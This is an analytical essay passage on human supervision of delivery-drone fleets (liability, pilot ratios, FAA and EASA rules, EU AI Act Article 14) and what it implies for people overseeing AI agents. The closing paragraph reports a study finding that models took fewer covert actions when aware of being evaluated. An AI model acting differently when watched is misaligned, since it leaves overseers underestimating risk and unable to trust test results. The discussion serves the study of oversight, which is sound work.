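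The directive also partly closes Matthias's gap, at least for compensation. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

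Victims depend on national legislation for these rights, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. If a country is late, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite that law.

### What money does not repair

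Making the company or the manufacturer pay compensates the injured man and protects the supervisor from a ruinous claim, but she can still face a regulatory penalty, prosecution, the loss of her job or public blame. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's family, but Vasquez, the safety driver, was the only person to face criminal charges.

A settlement can also end a dispute before anyone has to explain what happened, so a payment alone falls short of accountability in Lacher's sense. The injured man may want to know why the drone did not stop, and the supervisor may need that explanation to show she was not at fault.

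Defenders of strict liability can reply that it prevents unfair blame indirectly. A company that pays for every accident, whether or not the supervisor was careless, has a reason to find the cause and fix it. The company might turn on the automatic stop, for example, so that supervisors no longer face the 15-second deadline.

Making the company pay for accidents gives it a financial reason to prevent them only if prevention costs less than the accidents. Suppose it could cut the number of aircraft per supervisor from 20 to 10 by hiring a second person for the same 1,500 hours a year, at $60 an hour. This would cost $90,000 a year. If it prevented one $1 million accident every 20 years, it would save an average of $50,000 a year. A company that considered only its costs would keep 20 aircraft per supervisor and pay for the accidents, and the supervisor on duty could still be blamed for missing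 an alert.

Reducing that unfairness requires decisions about blame as well as money. An employer could promise not to discipline supervisors for failing in emergencies that its own tests show they cannot handle. Regulators and prosecutors could examine those tests before acting against a supervisor. This protection should not cover a supervisor who ignores an alert she had ample time to answer.

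## Proposals for keeping, changing or ending the supervisor's role

Protecting supervisors from unfair blame would still leave them with a job few people could do well. Pilot associations want a qualified pilot to be responsible for every aircraft, with very few aircraft per pilot. Some regulators and researchers accept more aircraft per supervisor but want supervisors to have regular work to keep them alert. Another proposal is for the supervisor to manage the fleet and its airspace while software controls each aircraft. The most radical proposal does not rely on the supervisor to stop fast failures and requires the automation to be safe enough by itself.

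### A pilot for every aircraft

In *Safe Small Commercial Unmanned Aircraft Operating Rules* (2020), the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) asks regulators to bar remote pilots from operating more than one drone at a time without advance written authorisation. IFALPA also wants limits on their working hours.

The federation set out its reasons in a 2017 position paper, which the Hong Kong Airline Pilots Association attached to its letter to Hong Kong's legislature, *Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017). The federation argued that shared airspace relies on the pilot's authority to depart from the rules in an emergency, and that an autonomous aircraft has nobody to use it. It also said that people can make decisions in ambiguous situations, take over when systems fail and learn as events unfold.

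But IFALPA also argues in the same paper that people who are not on board rarely have enough situation awareness to use these abilities, which weakens the case for remote pilots. IFALPA meant this as a reason to keep pilots in airliners, but it applies equally to someone at a desk with a single drone. Most of the associations' other evidence also comes from cockpits, where pilots have full controls and can feel what the aircraft is doing. IFALPA's *Dangers of RCO*, on reduced crew operations, says that many malfunctions would probably have ended in disaster without two pilots on the flight deck. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) holds in *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations (eMCO)* that automation is not yet mature enough for airliners with one pilot.

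A pilot with only one drone could watch it constantly, but at the illustrative fleet's failure rates, a fault that raises no alert would occur about once in 67 years of work, and nobody stays attentive for something that rare. Even an attentive pilot would react too slowly if the drone lost all lift. When alerts work, there is little evidence for requiring one pilot per drone, since NASA's pilots handled single conflicts almost as quickly with five aircraft as with one.

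Twenty aircraft on 10-minute flights make 120 deliveries an hour. If a supervisor costs $60 an hour, supervision adds 50 cents to each delivery when one person supervises all 20 aircraft, $2.50 when each person supervises four, and $10 when each supervises one.

### What the associations asked of Part 108

Pilot groups debating Part 108, the proposed US rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, have focused on right of way and operator qualifications. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association called the right-of-way rules its most significant concern (AOPA, 2025). Daleo reports in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* that pilot groups also objected to relaxed training and oversight for drone operators.

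The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of 39 unions, endorsed ALPA's comments on the proposal. In *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight”* (2025), it asked for certification equivalent to that of commercial pilots and called five hours of supervised experience too low, since other commercial operations require at least 25. It also agreed with ALPA that these hours should come from paid flights, because training never fully reproduces such flights.

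Training a supervisor by having her watch a fleet that rarely fails would accomplish little. In 25 hours of watching the illustrative fleet, she would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing an event that needed a human. She would learn the routine work, but in a simulator she could see 10 faults in an hour. The regular proficiency checks that the unions demand, like those airline pilots undergo, would do more for her if they included faults.

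In 2022 a committee advising the FAA proposed a compromise, a new rating for remote pilots that would test their knowledge of one-to-many operations, according to *FAA Committee Releases BVLOS Recommendations*. Of the committee's members, 64 supported its report, 20 of them with comments, and 10 voted against it, including ALPA and AOPA, according to JD Supra's *BVLOS Drone Operations*. The FAA then proposed to require no pilot certificate. The final rule may not differ much from that proposal. Pete Meachum, the transport department's chief of staff, said at an industry event that what is already public "is very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

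### Regular work to keep the supervisor engaged

If boredom is the problem, a company could keep 20 aircraft per supervisor and give her more to do. The best experimental support comes from Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, who in 1996 had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator while software monitored the engine gauges. Partway through, some participants took over the gauges for 10 minutes and then handed them back. Afterwards, they caught more of the failures that the software missed than participants whose gauges had stayed automated.

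Those participants took back the same task they later had to monitor. Other work can distract, as steering and managing fuel did in the earlier complacency experiments. The chimes that reminded students to look at their displays did not improve their scores. An extra task seems to help when it makes the supervisor examine something that could fail, and to have little effect or do some harm when it only fills time.

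For a delivery fleet, a suitable task might be to check each drone's planned route and landing site before launch. If 20 aircraft make 120 flights an hour, checking every flight for 10 seconds would take the supervisor 20 minutes of each hour. With 100 aircraft, an hour's flights would take 100 minutes to check. A supervisor of 20 aircraft could instead check one flight in 10 for 30 seconds, which would take six minutes an hour and show her how the software chooses landing sites.

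This work would probably become a formality if the plans were nearly always sound. The company could test for this by inserting a few bad plans and counting how many she approves. She would also need to be free to drop the task at once, because finishing a 30-second check would use up the 25 seconds she might have to avoid a light aircraft. A supervisor looking for something to do may also change plans that were fine, as participants did in the four-hour experiment at MIT.

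### Responsibility for the fleet and its airspace

Another way to give the supervisor useful work is to have her make decisions for the whole fleet while the software handles each aircraft. She would decide whether the weather is good enough to launch, which areas to close, and when to suspend flights. She would usually have minutes to make each decision, and one command could cover every aircraft.

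These decisions also come up more often than failures of individual aircraft. Suppose weather or other traffic requires a decision once every 25 hours on duty. The supervisor would make 60 such decisions a year, compared with six events involving a single aircraft. With 100 drones over the same city, she would make about the same number, because a storm requires one decision regardless of how many aircraft it threatens.

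Research on multi-aircraft operations gives some support to this approach. Samantha Emerson leads NASA-funded work on the subject at the research company Aptima. In Urban Air Mobility News' *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?*, she says an operator's limits depend on the surrounding traffic, the size of the area and the human's role, as well as the number of aircraft. Wing's pilots already worked partly this way in the 2024 trial, spending most of their time watching crewed traffic instead of individual drones.

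But most of them were slow to respond to worsening weather in their first session, and pausing departures for weather is the kind of decision this role consists of. A supervisor who is given the right decisions may still not notice when to make them, so the company would need an alert for each weather limit. It might also have the software pause launches by default until she approves a restart.

### The comparison with air traffic controllers

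In an interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024), Andy Lacher of NASA distinguished supervising many drones from controlling air traffic. He argued that a controller who oversees 15 or more flights is still managing one thing, "a chunk of airspace". A supervisor whose drones fly in several places has to understand each place separately, and may have to talk to several controllers at once. Lacher thinks this is so hard that multi-aircraft operations will have to do without routine voice contact. By his reasoning, 20 drones over one suburb could be easier to supervise than five over five cities.

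Controllers also have help that a drone supervisor lacks, because every airliner has pilots on board. Lacher points out that pilots judge whether they can carry out an instruction safely before they follow it. If a supervisor orders 20 drones home into a strong headwind and one lacks the battery to get there, its software has to detect this and land it somewhere else. Pilots also remain in command of their aircraft, so a controller is not legally responsible for everything that happens on board. If a company models the supervisor's job on a controller's, it therefore needs software that can replace the pilot, and the regulator should not also make the supervisor responsible for every flight as its pilot in command.

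Air traffic controllers face a version of the ratio problem in remote towers, which use cameras and screens to let one person serve several airports from a distant centre. According to African Pilot (2025), IFALPA and the ECA accept a controller handling several airports one at a time as an extension of normal practice, but regard handling several at once as something different. They also oppose choosing a backup airport that depends on the same centre as the destination, unless strong contingency arrangements exist. A drone company could apply the same principle by placing the people who take over in an emergency in a second control room. If they shared the supervisor's room, a power cut could stop both her and her backup from working.

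### Automation that meets the safety target alone

Some failures happen too fast for a supervisor to respond, however well the company designs her job. A regulator could therefore refuse to count her as a safeguard against these failures, and require the aircraft to meet the safety target without her. The operator and the manufacturer would be responsible for the result. Manna's founder already wants drones that stay safe without a connection to the ground. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes Part 108 as shifting the burden of compliance from pilots to the operator, and argues that this shift better reflects how companies run their drone programmes.

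This standard is less demanding than it sounds. If a supervisor prevents 29 percent of the automation's accidents, as in the earlier example, a company that counts her toward its safety target can use automation that would cause about 1.4 times as many accidents as the target allows. Without counting her, the company would have to reduce the automation's accidents by 29 percent, or by 16 percent after allowing for her own mistakes. Engineers may find that easier than keeping hundreds of people alert.

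Proving that the automation meets the target is harder. Suppose the target is at most one serious accident per million flight hours. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, showing with 95 percent confidence that the automation meets it takes about three million hours without a serious accident, or about 4.7 million if one occurs. The illustrative fleet flies 30,000 hours a year, so it would need a century to fly three million hours, while a company with 50 such fleets would need two years. A software update can change the accident rate, as it did when Amazon's drones mistook rain for the ground, so hours flown before the update may be weak evidence. The company would also need simulations and tests in which engineers disable sensors, motors and links.

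Backups help most when they fail for different reasons. Two protections that each fail once in 100 emergencies will fail together once in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If the second fails in a tenth of the cases in which the first does, they will fail together once in 1,000.

Collision avoidance is the clearest gap. CSIS explains that the FAA's proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position only in the airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a drone might not detect a light aircraft without a transmitter, and the supervisor could not act as a backup because the aircraft might not appear on her screen either. The aircraft's pilot could not be relied on to see the drone. AOPA cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that put the modelled chance of a pilot seeing a small drone at well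 under 10 percent. AOPA wants every drone flying beyond its operator's sight to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, in all airspace. CSIS would require independent detection wherever there is a meaningful risk of meeting them. The Transportation Trades Department also wants the FAA to validate the detection equipment instead of letting manufacturers declare that it works.

### Flights that pilots saved and flights they lost

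The main objection to relying on automation alone is that engineers can't test for failures they haven't imagined. FlightGlobal's *ALPA and union allies unite against pilot-less aircraft* reports that ALPA cites the ditching of US Airways Flight 1549. Geese disabled both engines just after the plane left New York in January 2009. The captain judged that he couldn't reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the strike. All 155 people on board survived.

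The autopilot was flying the Air France plane that crashed in 2009 until it lost reliable speed data and disconnected. FlightGlobal reports that safety experts think having automation in charge would have prevented the crash. For automation to prevent it, engineers would have had to build an autopilot that could fly safely without that data.

Two flights in October 2018 come closer to a fair test, because they involved the same aircraft and much the same fault. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused the software of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly. The first crew switched off the electric trim system and landed safely. The next day, another crew did not find that solution in time, and all 189 people on board died. A crew can rescue a flight from bad automation, but a manufacturer can't assume that every crew will.

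These cases don't show how often such rescues or crashes happen, and the famous ones of both kinds are unusual. A supervisor with 20 drones and a "land now" button also could not have done what the captain did over the Hudson.

How much an operator loses by removing people depends on whether the aircraft can end a flight safely when something fails. A parcel drone over open ground can release a parachute after almost any failure, including one that nobody predicted, and the company loses a drone. An airliner has no equivalent, and an air taxi has passengers who must survive the landing. The pilot associations' argument is therefore much stronger for passenger aircraft than for parcel drones. ALPA's president made that argument in *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you* (Ambrosi, 2024), where he objected to manufacturers' plans to replace airline pilots with technology.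 But ALPA (2018) also opposed a bill that would have funded research into remote and computer piloting of cargo aircraft, and without such research nobody can find out whether the associations are right.

### What a 1:20 operation could combine

| Proposal | What a 1:20 operation would have to do | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot for each aircraft | Employ 20 pilots at a time instead of one | Pilots wait years for an event and still can't stop the fastest failures |
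| Regular work | Give the supervisor about six minutes of flight checks an hour | Checks may become a formality |
| Responsibility for the fleet | Put all 20 aircraft in one area, with alerts for weather and traffic | Nobody watches the individual aircraft |
| Automation safe enough alone | Prove the accident rate without counting the supervisor | Failures that nobody tested |

A company that gives each supervisor 20 aircraft cannot also give every aircraft its own pilot permanently, but it could provide a pilot when an aircraft needs one, as the NASA team at Langley plans to do. Suppose 10 supervisors with 20 aircraft each share one specialist, who takes over any aircraft with a problem that leaves a few minutes to respond. At $60 an hour, the specialist would add five cents to each delivery. He would get far more practice than the supervisors, handling about 60 events a year compared with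 six for each of them. He would still average 25 working hours between events, so he would also need simulator sessions. If a storm disabled several aircraft at once, he could help only one at a time.

The other proposals are easier to combine. A supervisor can take responsibility for the airspace only if the automation can keep each aircraft safe without her, and she would learn how it behaves by checking a sample of routes and landing sites. The software would handle a failed motor or a light aircraft 25 seconds away, and the specialist would handle a blocked landing site. The supervisor would deal with storms and decide whether to ground the rest of the fleet after an unexplained crash.

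Once the automation meets the target, though, preventing accidents is little reason for the company to employ her. At one serious accident per million flight hours, her 20 aircraft would have one about every 33 years. If she prevented 29 percent of them, she would prevent one about every 115 years, at a cost of $90,000 a year. The company would have to justify her salary by the deliveries she keeps running and by the failures its engineers did not think of and so left out of the calculation.

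## What the aviation evidence means for human oversight of other AI systems

Companies also ask people to supervise software that screens job applicants, assesses insurance claims or writes code. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of many of these systems. The people who supervise them, like remote supervisors of drone fleets, may have a duty to correct the system without a realistic chance of doing so.

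### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI safety components in regulated products and AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and policing. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, the system must enable the people who oversee it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

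- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Oversight supplements the Act's other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that these cover areas including risk management, data, record keeping and accuracy. Article 14 gives oversight a particular role in reducing the risks that remain.

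The abilities listed in Article 14 of the EU AI Act cover three of the four steps a drone supervisor needs to prevent harm: noticing a problem, understanding it and having a command that works. The article does not mention the fourth step, acting in time, or limit how many systems one person may oversee, though a regulator could infer both requirements from the word "effectively".

The provision on automation bias is probably the weakest. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent this bias, so a provider could warn users about it without changing what they do. An inspector can check that a stop button exists, but needs a test, such as deliberately introducing faults, to find out whether anyone would press it when necessary.

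The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them that July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

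### Why drones are largely outside the Act

Article 14 will not apply directly to the software that flies a delivery drone, even after August 2028. Annex I lists regulated products in two sections. Those in Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, have to meet the Act's own requirements. Section B covers products with separate approval systems, including cars, trains, and uncrewed aircraft with their remote-control equipment. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few articles of the Act apply to Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them.

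The requirements are meant to apply to drones through aviation law instead. When the European Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements into account, including the one on human oversight. The July 2026 amendments extended this obligation to parts of the aviation regulation that the original Act left out.

"Take into account" is weaker than "apply", and the European Union wants the Commission to respect aviation's technical features and existing certification system. This flexibility is justified because a drone at 100 metres has to find somewhere to land before it can stop, whereas many computer programs can halt at any point.

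The exemption for aircraft does not cover everything a drone company does with AI. Annex III includes software that evaluates job applicants or monitors employees' performance, so a company could have to comply with Article 14 for a program that rates its remote supervisors, but not for the program that flies the drones.

### EASA's proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting the aviation rules. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) distinguished four levels of AI:

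| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

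Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 EASA opened a consultation on a concept paper about operations in which the human user is remotely present or absent (EASA, 2026). The illustrative fleet falls between Levels 2 and 3 because its supervisor oversees automatic decisions but intervenes only about six times a year and can't intervene at all in the fastest failures.

EASA's paper also states that putting a human in the loop is not enough. It calls for a workable role that covers training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the role expected of the human is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That role would not be realistic for a drone that loses all lift at 120 metres.

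EASA also suggests in the paper that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need qualification, a formal check of its reliability, if its outputs are fully and independently verified. This could give companies a financial incentive to claim that their staff check everything. An authority would need evidence that the staff find errors, not just a record of their approvals.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

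In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He found two faults in them, and argues that such requirements can do harm.

The first problem is that people generally cannot do what the policies expect. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones and cannot reliably tell which is which. The second problem follows from the first. If a policy assumes that a person will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and present that person as the safeguard. The policy then makes the algorithm look acceptable without improving it, and shifts responsibility from the people who chose it to the employee who uses it. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that it starts protecting the system before anything has gone wrong.

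A case from American health insurance illustrates Green's concern. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have examined the patients' files, yet their approval made each rejection look like a medical judgement.

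Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. Green does not conclude that agencies should simply remove the human.

The aviation evidence supports Green's first point for some tasks and contradicts it for others. Most of Wing's pilots were slow to respond to a weather change, but NASA's pilots, who had a clear alert, enough time and a command that worked, resolved nearly every conflict. A general claim that people can't oversee automation is therefore too strong, but these results support Green's demand for evidence about the particular task.

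Johann Laux offers another reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but thinks institutions can be designed to account for this, for example by having people decide collectively and justify their decisions. This could work for a benefits office that has a week to decide, but it doesn't help a supervisor who has 25 seconds. Article 14 applies a similar idea to remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

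### What the human is there to do

Green judges oversight mainly by whether it corrects errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles a person can have. The examples below apply these roles to drone fleets and public services.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias or unusual cases | Rejecting a landing site full of people |
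| Resilience | Provide a backup or an emergency stop | Grounding the fleet after an unexplained crash |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Explaining why an office refused a benefit |
| Dignitary | Respect the person affected | Hearing that applicant's appeal in person |
| Accountability | Have someone to answer or pay | Being named as remote pilot in command |
| Stand-in | Show that human values or oversight are present | Reassuring the public that a pilot is on duty |
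| Friction | Slow the process down | Approving each launch |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keeping a pilot employed |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Talking to air traffic control |

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what role the human should serve, even though different roles need different skills and working conditions. Roles can also conflict. A supervisor who approves every launch may usefully slow operations, but each approval takes attention away from aircraft already in the air.

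This partly answers Green. An official who hears an appeal may treat the applicant with respect even if her decisions are no more accurate than the algorithm's. The answer is much weaker for physical safety. A man injured by a drone gains little from a supervisor who had no time to stop it, and it is unfair to hold her accountable if she could not have prevented the injury.

A system may satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions if engineers have done the corrective work in advance, but the company should not tell the public that the supervisor does it.

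### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching the web, editing files and running code. Some users approve each step, while others let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic analysed how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for permission in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

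These users seem to be moving from approving actions to management by exception, as drone operators have done. The rise in interruptions is evidence that they haven't simply stopped paying attention as they came to trust the software. But interruptions may also have risen because experienced users give the agent harder work. Anthropic, which was studying its own product, did not measure how many serious errors either group missed.

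Users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), an Anthropic post about a feature that lets software make many of these decisions. Anthropic presents the feature as a response to users paying less attention after many approvals. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users had stopped checking, because most requests may have been harmless.

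Suppose one person supervises 10 agents that each ask for permission 12 times an hour. She gets 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds, and 840 in a seven-hour day. If one in 200 is harmful, she should refuse about four a day. At an approval rate of 93 percent she refuses about 59, which could include all, some or none of the harmful ones.

The experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gives some idea of how well people check an agent's work. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent made a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how involved people were in each stage. Involvement helped in some conditions, but people easily misjudged plans that seemed plausible.

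A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. The paper's new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A company that measured only speed and confidence would conclude that oversight had improved.

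Neither experiment tested how performance changes as one person supervises more agents, whereas NASA compared one, three and five aircraft. The two experiments therefore provide no basis for setting a maximum number of agents per supervisor.

### How agents differ from aircraft

| | Delivery drones | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to minutes, while the aircraft keeps flying | Almost none once an action starts, but the agent can usually wait for approval |
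| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a crash | People can restore many files, but not recall leaked data |
| Known safe state | On the ground in a clear place, which takes time to reach | Often a simple pause |
| Clarity of failure | Often physical, such as a weak battery | Often a plausible answer that is wrong |
| Similarity | Usually identical aircraft doing the same job | Often one underlying model doing many different jobs |

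An agent can delete a folder in less time than a drone takes to fall, so a person watching it can't react quickly enough to stop some actions. But the company can require approval first, and the agent can wait as long as necessary, whereas a drone uses up its battery while it waits. NASA's response times therefore have little bearing on agents that stop and ask, though they are a useful warning about agents that act unless somebody objects.

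A company can reduce the number of approvals by requiring them only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the agent actions it studied on its public platform appeared irreversible. If 10 agents took 1,000 actions an hour and the same share applied, a supervisor would have eight decisions an hour, with more than seven minutes for each. The software would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably, and a series of reversible steps can still add up to damage that is expensive to repair.

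Pausing an AI agent usually does little harm, so its supervisor can act on weaker evidence than a drone supervisor can. In the earlier signal-detection example, the best threshold caught 77 percent of rare faults when a miss was 100 times worse than a false alarm. If pauses do so little harm that a miss is 1,000 times worse, the best threshold catches 93 percent but causes about 67 unnecessary pauses per 1,000 looks. That would be far too many for drones that had to land each time, but it may be acceptable for agents that can resume a minute later.

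Pausing an AI system can cause harm. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database may leave it unusable, and one that controls a power plant or a hospital's systems, like a drone in flight, cannot always stop safely. Engineers have to design a safe stopping point for these systems before a stop button is much use.

An AI agent's errors can be harder to spot than a drone's. A drone 200 metres off its route is plainly in the wrong place, and software can raise an alert, but an agent that misreads a contract may produce a fluent summary with no sign of trouble. The supervisor then has to redo part of the work to find the error, which takes far longer than glancing at a map. Better alerts are the most promising remedy for a drone fleet, but they are harder to build when nobody can specify what a wrong answer looks like.

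Twenty drones over one suburb share the same weather, airspace and emergency procedures, but ten AI agents might be writing code, answering customers and booking travel, so their supervisor has to reorient herself each time she switches. Andy Lacher's point about drones in several places applies here too, and a low ratio of agents to supervisors may not be enough if every task is different. Agents built on one model can also share a weakness, just as Amazon's drones shared a software update that made them misread rain.

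### Which findings transfer

The research on attention transfers best because it concerns people more than aircraft. Someone who sees few errors will tend to expect few, and users of a detector with many false alarms will learn to dismiss its alerts. The research on skill also transfers. A programmer who only approves an agent's code gets less practice at finding the faults that the agent can't find, although studies of pilots can't show how quickly programmers would lose that skill.

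Supervision ratios from aviation don't apply to other AI systems. Wing's permission for one person to supervise 100 drones depends on particular aircraft, routes and automatic responses, so it can't justify giving one employee 100 AI agents to supervise. The lack of time in an aviation emergency also doesn't show that oversight of slow office decisions is hopeless.

Testing oversight should be easier for many AI agents than for drones. A company can run the same task twice on copies of its files, once with a supervisor and once without, and compare the damage. It can also collect evidence quickly. If one in 100 of the 120 hourly requests were a fault planted as a test, a supervisor would face 29 of them in about 24 working hours, while the supervisor of 20 drones would take nearly five years to face 29 real events. As with drones, though, frequent test faults could inflate the supervisor's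 score.

An AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, a problem with no good parallel in aviation, where a worn motor fails in the same way whether or not anyone is watching. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. Engineers can avoid this problem when they test the supervisor by writing the faults themselves. They can't avoid it when they test how often the agent needs her to intervene, because that depends on the agent's own behaviour. A company may therefore underestimate how much work it is leaving to the supervisor.
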